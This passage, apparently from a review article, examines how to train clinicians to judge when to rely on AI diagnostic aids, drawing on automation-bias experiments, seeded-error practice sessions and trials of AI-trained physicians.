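The tutorial also left gaps in the radiologists' knowledge. The AI labelled its confidence in each prediction as low, medium or high, but even a "high" confidence warning of cancer had a positive predictive value of only 0.38, so most nodules flagged this way were harmless. Participants found the predictive values hard to interpret. They also asked for more information about the data behind the AI and how its developers had decided which nodules were cancer, much as the pathologists in *Hello AI* had.

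Overall trust in the AI didn't change after onboarding. It later fell among the radiologists who saw explanations (P = .02), some of whom noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules with the same listed features. Ewals and colleagues think this loss may have been appropriate. But two radiologists had written the feature lists to simulate explanations, and the AI hadn't used them, so the mismatch could have come from the lists rather than from any inconsistency in the AI.

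### Choosing the teaching cases

An expert radiologist picked the scans for the Dutch study. A computer could instead search a hospital's old cases for the ones that would teach a particular doctor the most. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a method for doing this:

1. Collect cases that have known answers and that the AI didn't train on. For each one, estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
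2. Estimate whom the person would trust on each case before any teaching. For example, people might rely on the AI only when they are unsure of their own answer.
3. Predict how each possible teaching case would change this. The method assumes that people remember a teaching case and apply its lesson to any case that is similar enough. If a new case resembles several teaching cases, the most similar ones count most.
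4. Choose the teaching case, and the size of the region of similar cases around it, that would prevent the most wrong decisions across the whole collection.
5. Repeat the search until there are enough teaching cases.

Let D be the set of teaching cases so far and L(D) the number of wrong decisions the person would make after learning from them. Each step adds the case z and region size γ that minimize L(D + (z, γ)). The designer can also require that a minimum share of the cases in a region call for the same choice. Without this condition, the algorithm might choose a region such as "spots near bone", where a doctor should sometimes trust the software and sometimes not.

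An invented example shows how the choice works. A hospital has 200 old films and knows how often the software and one of its doctors read them correctly:

| Where the spot is, or how staff took the film | Films | Software right | Doctor right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open lung** | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| **Beside the end of a rib** | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| **Behind the heart** | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| **Film taken in bed** | 20 | 12 | 14 |

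Suppose the doctor starts by accepting all of the software's readings and gets 151 films right. The most valuable lesson is a rib case, which teaches the doctor to read such films without the software and raises the total by 12, to 163. A lesson using a film taken in bed adds another 2, bringing the total to 165. Teaching cases from open lung or behind the heart would add nothing, because the doctor is already right to accept the software's readings there.

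A colleague with the same skill who ignores the software gets 142 right. The best first lesson for this doctor is an open-lung case (+15), followed by a case from behind the heart (+8), which also brings the total to 165. A rib case would not help. A standard tutorial about the software's failures would suit the first doctor but not the second, who needs to see the software succeed.

In the teaching session, the learner answers each selected case and then finds out whether they and the AI were right. The program also describes the surrounding region and shows two cases near its edge that call for opposite choices. Finally, the learner writes down when to trust the AI and what the cases in the region have in common.

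Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on online crowd workers, who answered questions about written passages with an AI's help. About half of those who received the teaching worked out where the AI failed, and their performance improved. This finding has the same weakness as the comparison of pathologists who did or didn't mention the rule. Workers who grasped the lesson may also have been more attentive, which could explain part of their advantage. Comparing everyone who received the teaching with everyone who didn't gives a fairer measure of its value.

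Using the method in a hospital would raise further problems. It needs an estimate of how often the doctor is wrong in each region, which could require the doctor to read many old films without the AI. It also treats the doctor's skill as fixed, although a resident's may improve within months. And the designers have to guess which cases the doctor will regard as similar. They can use the AI's measure of similarity, but two films that the AI rates as similar may look quite different to a radiologist.

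### Putting the error boundary into words

A written description can give learners the pattern directly, so they don't have to work it out from teaching cases. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose that developers test how an AI performs on particular groups of cases and tell users the results. For the X-ray software, a description might read, "right on only half of films with a spot beside the end of a rib".

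In 2023, Mozannar and other colleagues automated this step. Their program grouped cases into regions where the human and the AI differed in accuracy, and a language model described each region in words. The program then found cases that fitted the description but were outside the region, and the language model used them to refine the description. People who learned these descriptions classified images more accurately with an AI's help. But people who learned descriptions of a language model's strengths and weaknesses did no better at answering exam questions with its help.

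In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated three possible explanations for why the second attempt failed.

Stringham and colleagues checked whether the language model's errors followed a pattern that could be taught. They used two measures for any group of questions. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They considered a group worth teaching if both were high enough, and set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or one wrong answer in three. In the health questions from the same exam collection, two subjects met both criteria and together accounted for 36.7% of the model's errors.

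Another possibility was that the program had described the patterns badly. To check, Stringham and colleagues used a second language model to score how well several methods recovered the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The 2023 method never scored above 3.25. Showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often came closer to 4. On the health questions, no method scored above 3.5. They report that a description scoring 3 often leaves out something essential, so people who learned from the 2023 descriptions may have been given a poor account of the model's weaknesses.

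Finally, the earlier experiment might have measured the wrong thing by counting how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. Someone can rightly decide not to trust the model on a question and still answer it incorrectly on their own. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the model for each question, and checked whether they avoided it when it was likely to be wrong.

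The researchers recruited 20 people from their personal network of doctoral students in language technology and the students' friends, after a trial with online workers produced too many careless or confused answers. Some participants knew far more about language models than most clinicians do. Each participant judged 20 questions, learned the 2023 descriptions and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants improved (P = .0009), and those without graduate training in computer science improved the most.

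The study had no group that judged the questions twice without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from judging them a second time. Accuracy at predicting the model's failures also didn't improve in every subject. It rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 40% on anatomy. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. Similarly, a doctor who has learned to distrust marks beside rib ends might begin to dismiss correct marks beside the collarbone.

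A doctor can also learn to predict when an AI will fail and still make worse decisions. In the invented hospital, the software is wrong on 16 of the 40 films with a spot behind the heart and right on 24, an error ratio of 0.67. That is above the 0.5 limit, so a teacher who followed that limit would warn the doctor not to use the software on those films. But the doctor alone reads only 16 of them correctly, so a doctor who obeyed the warning would make eight more mistakes, despite scoring well on a test of when the software fails.

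The 2021 method avoids this problem by comparing the software's accuracy with the doctor's. Stringham and colleagues say how to help people who know they shouldn't rely on an AI but can't do the task themselves is an open question. For spots behind the heart, the most useful lesson may be that neither the software's reading nor the doctor's is good enough and the patient needs a CT scan.

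## Practice with an AI that fails

Clinicians also learn an AI's weaknesses by using it, but a good system makes mistakes so rarely that this takes a long time. If an AI errs at random in 5% of cases, the chance of encountering no errors in n cases is 0.95ⁿ, so about 36% of clinicians would encounter none in their first 20 cases. A clinician would need 59 cases for a 95% chance of encountering at least one.

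A doctor who has seen one error knows that the software can fail, but not on which films. Particular kinds of error take much longer to turn up than a first error of any kind. If a fifth of the X-ray software's errors are marks on the ends of ribs, a doctor will see one such mark for every five errors, on average. If 2% of films contain a nodule and the software misses one nodule in ten, it will miss a nodule on about one film in 500.

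| Event | Share of films | Films needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| **Any error** | 5% | 59 |
| **A mark on the end of a rib** | 1% | 299 |
| **A missed nodule** | 0.2% | 1,497 |

Even after 1,497 films, the doctor may not realise that the software has missed anything, because it leaves both films with missed nodules and films of healthy lungs unmarked. Each correct output also gives the doctor more reason to trust the software. The Dratsch mammography experiment deliberately used this effect. Sánchez notes that its first ten suggestions, all correct, served to establish the system's credibility.

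A trainer can add AI errors to practice cases. Doctors can then see in an hour, without harming any patient, mistakes that might otherwise take years to appear.

### Practice with missed alarms

The most detailed experiments on this kind of training come from a psychology laboratory in Berlin, where engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within range until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer's log recorded everything they looked at. They also had to write down a gas level every minute and click on a symbol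 that appeared at random, so they couldn't give the aid their full attention.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 students on this system and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. The students learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it.

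The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half the students and missed two of the ten for the other half. The second group wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so none of them could overlook a miss. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

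| | Warning only | Warning and practice with misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault** | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| **Omission errors at the aid's first miss** | 80% | 18.2% |
| **Omission errors at the aid's second miss** | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The percentages for the first miss are 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11. The difference was statistically significant despite the small numbers. Every group was warned, so the experiment shows that the warning left most students unprepared but can't show that it was useless.

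By the second miss, the warning-only students did about as well as the others, presumably because they had just experienced a miss. One miss during the work seems to have been as instructive as two in training. In a hospital, though, that first miss could delay a patient's diagnosis, and having clinicians experience it in training instead would avoid the harm.

The experiment gives little evidence of how long the lesson lasts. The test followed the training on the same day, and the second miss came only three faults after the first. The aid also failed about as often in the test (3 faults in 14) as in training (2 in 10), but a doctor trained with frequent errors would go back to software that rarely makes them.

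### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Practice with missed alarms did not help the students when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. At the 14th fault, 74% of them made a commission error by sending the repair order the aid suggested, and the rate was about the same in both groups.

To find out how carefully students checked a diagnosis, Bahner and colleagues calculated a verification score:

verification score = relevant readings the student looked at ÷ all readings relevant to checking the diagnosis

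A score of 0 means the student checked nothing, and 1 means the check was complete. Suppose a doctor using the X-ray software has to do three things to rule out a rib end: study the spot, trace the rib and open last year's film. A doctor who skips only the old film would score 0.67.

The students averaged 0.60 on the first nine faults, with no difference between the groups. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had averaged 0.89, and those who accepted it had averaged 0.49. The aid was working perfectly during those nine faults, so in principle a trainer could use such a score to identify people at risk before they make a mistake. But only about six students caught the wrong diagnosis, so the gap between the averages is a rough estimate.

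In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, Bahner and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Students who encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning, although their checks were still incomplete. But they looked at no more readings than the other students when the aid reported no fault.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge an aid's alarms separately from its diagnoses, which is sensible when only one of them is unreliable. They recommend that training include failures of every function. After a session full of false marks from the X-ray software, a doctor might learn to question its marks but still be just as likely to overlook a nodule it didn't mark.

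In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested whether seeing one wrong diagnosis makes people less likely to be misled by the next. They used a newer version of the simulation with 88 engineering students. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In both groups, it then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end.

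| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Commission errors, no earlier failure | Commission errors, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| **20** | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| **Total** | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The overall difference was statistically significant (P < .03). Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those whose aid failed early looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to check it, compared with 92.0% for the rest, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as it worked well again, but they kept checking just as thoroughly. If clinicians respond the same way, a trainer could use seeded errors to improve their checking without permanently damaging their trust in a good system.

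The table gives less evidence that the protection lasts. Nearly all the benefit was among students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the early failure. After 20, the difference was three errors against two. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with 22 students in each group they could easily have missed one. Software that is right on 95% of films will often give a doctor more than 20 correct outputs in a row.

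Two of the 44 students whose AI failed early still followed the wrong diagnosis, which is consistent with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent automation bias. But that review's doubts about simple practice may not apply here, because these students practiced with an AI that failed, which is very different from practicing with one that never does.

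The simulation had an advantage over most clinical work because students soon found out about their mistakes. After a wrong repair order, the warning light stayed red. A doctor who orders a needless scan may see the result within days, but one who misses a nodule may never hear about it, so someone has to supply that feedback in medical training.

### Looking without seeing

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about a fifth of the students who made the commission error followed the aid's advice even though they had looked at all the evidence against it.

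In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 students diagnose faults, 42 of them with an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had called up every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong. Students who caught the error spent more time than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

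In the 88-student experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation just after the final decision and asked the students what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had checked too little. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far below normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

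Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Memory could also explain some of it, since a student who had just accepted a diagnosis might remember the readings as fitting it. But only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar trouble recalling what they had checked, so generally poor memory for readings is unlikely to be the cause.

In training, a rule such as "always open last year's film" may not be enough, because a doctor can obey it, glance at the old film and see what the software has led them to expect. A trainer could instead ask the doctor to say what the old film shows at the marked spot before deciding about the new scan.

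Students also checked less when checking took more effort. In the 56-student experiment, they completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which required them to try out changes to the system. Students with the most automated aid tended to skip these extra steps. A practice session should therefore include cases where the decisive evidence takes effort to find, such as an old film stored at another hospital.

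The Berlin results can't predict how much a hospital would gain. The participants were engineering students who used the system for hours, not clinicians who had used it for months. The readings always showed when a diagnosis was wrong, but an X-ray may leave even a careful doctor unsure. The size of the problem also varied between experiments. Among students who had never met a wrong diagnosis before, about 43% accepted the first one in the 56-student experiment, 20% in the 88-student experiment and 74% in the 2008 experiment. The 88-student experiment included an extra practice session, which may explain part of the difference.

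### From control rooms to hospitals

No trial in PubMed appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to practise with a failing AI and then measured whether they made better decisions. The case for this method in medicine rests on the Berlin experiments and on experience with simulation in other medical training.

Hospitals already have much of what they would need for this training. In medical simulation, a team treats a mannequin or an actor in a realistic room, then discusses the exercise in a structured debriefing led by a trained teacher. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, propose adding an AI with a defined role to these exercises. A briefing would explain what the AI does and where it is known to fail. The AI would then make planned mistakes so that clinicians could practise overriding it, and the debriefing would include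 questions about how they responded to the incorrect advice.

Shaikh and Eppich want scenarios to include misuse as well as disuse, such as a team ignoring a correct warning while a patient gets worse. They also want the simulated AI to resemble a real one in how fast it responds, how it expresses uncertainty and how it fails. If its errors were absurd, clinicians would catch them easily and learn little about the plausible ones.

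The results would be difficult to measure. According to Shaikh and Eppich, the standard scales for judging teamwork in operating theatres and emergencies cover only how people work with each other. They do not record whether a team asked the AI for necessary information or overrode it for a good reason. Few teachers know how to run a debriefing about an AI, and nobody has established that good performance in such a simulation carries over to patients. Shaikh and Eppich call for studies that follow trainees into practice.

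Airline pilots must regularly do this kind of training in realistic flight simulators, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by doctors and aviation specialists. The European Union requires 48 hours every three years. Ong and colleagues propose regular scenarios in which a clinical AI fails, followed by debriefings where clinicians reflect on their decisions. Some eye surgeons already practise in a similar way for a rare failure, the loss of the gel inside the eye during an operation, but hospitals organise these drills irregularly.

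Ong and colleagues also suggest making the AI temporarily unavailable without warning. This would test whether clinicians can work without it, but it wouldn't prepare them for bad advice, which is harder to notice than an outage because a wrong output looks like any other.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Manufacturers specify when pilots may use an automatic landing system, including the strongest permitted crosswind, so trainers know which conditions to simulate. Ong and colleagues point out that language models have no such defined boundaries, and it is unclear whether engineers can build them in. Trainers could insert known errors, such as an invented drug interaction, but couldn't cover every way a chatbot might go wrong.

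Aviation also shows that regular training doesn't eliminate the problem. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic system to control the aircraft's speed without realising they had set it up incorrectly. The aircraft slowed too much to stay in the air and crashed at San Francisco.

Radiologists could practise without a simulation centre, because they can read old films again. Hodder, a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology, suggests that hospitals collect their AI's misreadings, such as a surgical scar marked as pneumonia, and use them for teaching. In another proposed exercise, residents would review scans on which the AI had flagged bleeding around the brain, then say whether they agreed and why.

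Both exercises would need additional cases. Residents who see only misreadings can score full marks by rejecting every AI reading, so the first exercise would also need correct readings. The flagged brain scans would include correct flags and false alarms, but no bleeding that the AI had missed. In the Berlin experiments, practice with one kind of failure did not protect students against another, so the residents would also need unflagged scans, some with bleeding and some without.

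Nurses and doctors learning to use sepsis software need practice with simulated patients whose condition changes more than they need a set of images. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends simulations in which the AI gives deliberately wrong advice, combined with an independent first assessment, a structured search for contradictions and a pause when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. If a programme with all four parts worked well, researchers would still need to test the parts separately to learn which had helped.

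Trainers must be sure that the advice they call wrong is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues checked this for the intensive-care scenarios in their eye-tracking study. Three doctors wrote six sepsis cases based on infections common in British intensive care, including pneumonia and a perforated bowel. The cases were then tested on other doctors, who agreed with 93% of the ratings of the advice as safe or unsafe. A training team could do the same and discard or rewrite any case on which experienced clinicians disagree.

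Language models could make it cheaper to produce enough cases. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, who used fictional cases with radiology residents, see this as an advantage of such cases and suggest that hospitals could use them to test how staff work with an AI before introducing it. Experts would still have to review each case. Written cases can't teach a doctor to find an unmarked nodule, because the description already mentions it.

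### A model practice session

A practice session for doctors who will use the chest X-ray software might combine these ideas as follows. The details are invented, and the session as a whole is untested.

The aims should describe decisions. After the session, the doctors should follow up correct marks, dismiss marks on the ends of ribs, and find nodules and collapsed lungs that the software leaves unmarked. In the briefing, the trainer explains what the software looks for, where it tends to fail and how often it errs on the ward. The doctors then read 40 films, in random order:

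| Film | Software's output | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **Nodule in open lung** | Marked | 10 |
| **Healthy lungs** | No mark | 12 |
| **End of a rib** | Wrongly marked | 4 |
| **Nodule beside a rib** | Marked | 4 |
| **Nodule behind the heart** | Missed | 4 |
| **Nodule behind the heart** | Marked | 4 |
| **Collapsed lung, no nodule** | No mark | 2 |

The software is wrong on eight films, four with false alarms and four with misses. On the two films with a collapsed lung, it works as designed, but the doctor still has to find the collapse. The correctly marked nodules beside ribs and behind the heart keep doctors from concluding that every mark there is false.

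On half the films of each kind, the doctor gives one answer before seeing the software's output and another after, so that the trainer can measure overreliance and underreliance. On the other half, the output appears with the film, as it would on the ward, because a doctor who has already searched a film alone is less likely to overlook a problem the software didn't mark.

After every ten films, the trainer reveals the correct answers, including the misses, which the doctors might otherwise never discover. The program also keeps a log of what each doctor opened. In the debriefing, the trainer uses it, together with the doctor's own account, to work out why an error happened. For a doctor who accepted a false mark on a rib, there are several possibilities:

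| What happened | Likely problem | Further practice |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor never opened last year's film** | Too little checking | Cases that only the old film can settle |
| **The doctor opened it but can't say what it showed** | Looking without seeing | Describing the old film aloud before deciding |
| **The doctor saw that the spot was a rib but trusted the mark** | Too much weight on the AI's advice | Reviewing how often the software is wrong about ribs |
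| **The doctor looked carefully but couldn't tell a rib from a nodule** | Limited reading skill | Ordinary teaching in reading X-rays |

The trainer should also discuss, in the same way, correct marks that doctors rejected. A doctor who dismissed a real nodule beside a rib may have applied the warning about ribs too broadly.

Several weeks later, the doctors read new films, because they might remember the old ones. A retest of 100 films with ten software errors would be closer to ward conditions than the practice set was. One doctor's results would still be imprecise, since a single decision would change the proportion of errors accepted by 10 percentage points. To evaluate the session, the hospital would have to combine the results of many doctors and compare them with those of colleagues who had practised for the same time on films with correct output only. This would show whether the seeded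 errors had helped or only the extra reading.

### The cost of too many errors

The software is wrong on 20% of the films in the practice set, and a serious drawback is that a doctor might conclude it is wrong just as often on the ward.

In the earlier example, the AI is right in 90% of cases and the clinician in 80%, with independent errors. When they disagree and one of them is right, the AI is right 69% of the time. If the clinician had practised on cases where the AI was wrong half the time, the AI would have been right in only 20% of such disagreements. A clinician who expected the same on the ward would have good reason to overrule the AI every time. They would then be right in 80 of 100 cases, 10 fewer than if they always accepted its advice. Even a practice set with 20% errors would make the two seem equally likely to be right in such disagreements.

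In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how the errors people see an AI make affect their later use of it. The participants were 577 US adults, not clinicians, and the AI had to draw diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched ten attempts and was randomly assigned to see one, three or five of them fail. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

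The participants could then pay to use the AI themselves. For each new diagram, they stated the most they would pay, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents. The program drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the AI. This gave participants a reason to bid what they thought using the AI was worth.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the failure rate |
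|---|---|---|
| **1** | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| **3** | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| **5** | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more failures bid less, and the differences were statistically significant. The last column gives the bid of someone who expects to succeed as often as the AI did in the demonstration and doesn't mind taking a risk. Participants bid less than this even after seeing a single failure. They had to write the instructions themselves, so some of the shortfall may reflect doubts about doing that well, or a dislike of gambling, rather than underreliance. But the demonstration alone caused the decline from 27 to 21 cents.

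Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. A trainer may therefore be able to seed errors in whichever cases the real software gets wrong, even if some look easy to a doctor, without causing much extra distrust. This is a tentative inference from one experiment with diagrams. The bids also measured willingness to use a tool at all, while a doctor using the X-ray software must decide about each mark separately.

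The Berlin experiments don't show whether seeded errors cause underreliance in that sense. The students didn't give their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's, so it isn't known how often they rejected a correct diagnosis that was better than the one they would have made alone. More thorough checking does no harm, apart from the time it takes, if the doctor still accepts good advice.

A trainer can try to limit the distrust by telling doctors that the practice set contains far more errors than they will meet on the ward, and by giving them the real error rate for each kind of film. Anthis and colleagues showed participants a summary of the failures after the demonstration, but did not test whether telling them the real rate was different would have raised their bids. A safer session might therefore end with a long series of films at the software's usual error rate, so that the doctors get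 used to accepting correct marks again and the trainer can see whether they still check the marks beside ribs.

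## Courses and warnings about AI error

Telling clinicians that an AI makes mistakes is much easier than building practice cases around those mistakes. But warnings may achieve little if, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The aviation experiments behind this conclusion had more mixed results. In one, a short explanation of automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong prompts, but they still missed problems that the automated aid didn't flag.

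### Knowing that an aid can fail

The students in Skitka's simulated flights knew that their automated aid could make mistakes but still relied on it too much. In one experiment, 40 students flew with the aid and 40 without it. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events in the flights and gave a false prompt on another six.

All the students with the aid recalled afterwards that their gauges and other instruments were always accurate, and 37 of the 40 recalled that the aid was not. On average, they guessed that its prompts were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Most of these students would have done well on a quiz about the aid's reliability, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six false prompts. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among the students who had no aid and had to watch the instruments themselves.

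Students who thought the aid gave more false prompts followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). A stronger warning might therefore help, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because students who spotted more of the false prompts would follow fewer and report more whether or not they distrusted the aid beforehand.

Students who used the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events (about 89) than students without it (about 84). Any warning would have to reduce the errors without losing that benefit.

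### Explaining the bias

Skitka's next experiment compared three kinds of instruction. The participants were 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. All of them again heard that only the instruments were fully reliable. The rest of the instruction differed:

| Instruction | False prompts followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| **You can check the aid's prompts against the instruments** | 3.84 (64%) |
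| **You must check every prompt** | 3.31 (55%) |
| **You must check every prompt, because people tend to rely too much on such aids and make two kinds of error, which you can avoid as follows** | 2.59 (43%) |

The students who were told about automation bias followed about a third fewer false prompts than those given the usual instructions. They also did significantly better than the students who were only told to check, which had no significant effect by itself. Knowing why a check matters seems to have made the students more likely to do it.

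The explanation didn't eliminate automation bias, since even the best-instructed students followed more than two in five false prompts. A hospital would still welcome a one-third reduction from a few minutes of explanation if the effect lasted and clinicians didn't start rejecting good advice. The experiment doesn't show whether either condition would hold, because the students flew straight after the instruction and Skitka did not compare how the three groups responded to correct prompts.

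The explanation made no difference to omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever they had heard. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the journal version of the study, also reports that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

A likely reason is that a false prompt gives the user a cue to check. A student who remembers the lesson can glance at one gauge and see that the prompt is wrong. When the aid gives no prompt, nothing reminds the student of the lesson, and the student has to keep scanning every gauge while steering. Similarly, a lecture on automation bias might persuade a doctor to look twice at a box on an X-ray but have little effect on how the doctor searches the unmarked parts of the lungs. In the Berlin experiments, practice with missed alarms did reduce omission errors, so courses may need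 to combine explanation with practice.

### A second person, a reminder and a sense of responsibility

Skitka also tested two measures that hospitals might think of first. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every prompt from the aid, but this had no effect on either kind of error. Some students flew in pairs. The pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many false prompts as students flying alone.

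A second clinician may still help. The co-pilots watched the same screen with the same aid and also had arithmetic to do. Two radiologists who read a film separately, before either sees the software's marks, are much less likely to share an error caused by the software.

Professional pilots made these errors too. In a 1998 study of pilots trained on highly automated aircraft, Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data. Careful pilots may both feel responsible and check more, in which case a course that stressed responsibility would change little. A reminder that "the final decision is yours" resembles the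 accountability the researchers imposed, which made no significant difference.

Some of the pilots also falsely remembered seeing instrument readings that would have fitted the aid's message. An instructor who asks clinicians whether they checked the evidence may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

### What an AI literacy course teaches

Courses for clinicians now cover more than a warning. An AI literacy course teaches how a kind of AI works and how to use it, usually without preparing clinicians for one particular product. The best-studied example is a 20-hour course taken by physicians in Pakistan, which covered three subjects:

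- **What language models can do.** This gives physicians a general mental model, for instance that a model can write a fluent answer about a disease and still get the dose wrong.
- **Prompt engineering,** or how to word a request. A physician who types "chest pain, 50, what is it?" will get a less useful answer than one who adds how long the pain has lasted, what brings it on and which drugs the patient takes.
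- **Critical evaluation of the output.** Physicians learn to judge whether the evidence supports the model's answer before they act on it.

(The examples are illustrations, not extracts from the course.)

A team that includes researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences has run several trials with physicians trained to use AI. One of them, listed on FindATrial as *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, was open only to physicians who had at least 10 hours of instruction on ChatGPT or a similar model, including hands-on practice.

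Good prompting makes a bad answer from ChatGPT less likely, but only critical evaluation helps a physician who has already received one. A physician could therefore learn to prompt much better and still be no better at spotting wrong answers. Critical evaluation is also the part of the course closest to Skitka's explanation of automation bias.

### Diagnosis after the course

Trained physicians gained a great deal from ChatGPT-style advice in the team's first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The researchers randomly assigned 60 licensed physicians who had already been trained in AI to use conventional resources with or without a language model. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose up to six written cases. Graders scored each answer for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed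 next steps.

Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% per case and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% CI, 22.8 to 32.2). Time per case did not clearly differ between the groups, averaging just over ten minutes in both.

Both groups had taken the training and differed in their access to the model, so the result can't support the researchers' conclusion that AI education is needed. Physicians who had never attended a course might have gained just as much from the model.

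The small gain from GPT-4 in the American trial mentioned earlier seems at first to strengthen the case for training. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested physicians who had not taken the Pakistani course. Those without the model scored 74%, and those with it scored only two points higher. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it.

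The American physicians began with much higher scores, so they had less room to improve. One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the model's advantage each group picked up:

| | Gain with the model | Model alone, compared with physicians without it | Share of the advantage gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pakistan, trained** | 27.5 points | about 39 points | 71% |
| **United States** | 2 points | 16 points | 13% |

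(The 39 points add the physicians' gain to the 11.5 points by which the model alone beat the physicians who used it.)

The gap between 71% and 13% could mean that the course reduced underreliance, or that physicians who are less sure of a diagnosis take more advice, with or without a course. The two trials differed in country, physician experience and date, so the comparison can suggest that training helps but can't establish it. Greater willingness to accept advice, whatever the cause, helps only when the advice is good.

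### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how bad advice affects trained physicians. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed the 20-hour course each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference sources.

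The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers in much the same way as in the first trial, without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
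| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| **Leading diagnosis correct** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the errors' effect, because the second group also received sound advice on three cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole 14-point difference came from the flawed half of the cases, where the loss would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Since the errors could mislead only the physicians who read the advice, their loss on the flawed cases may have been nearer 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7).

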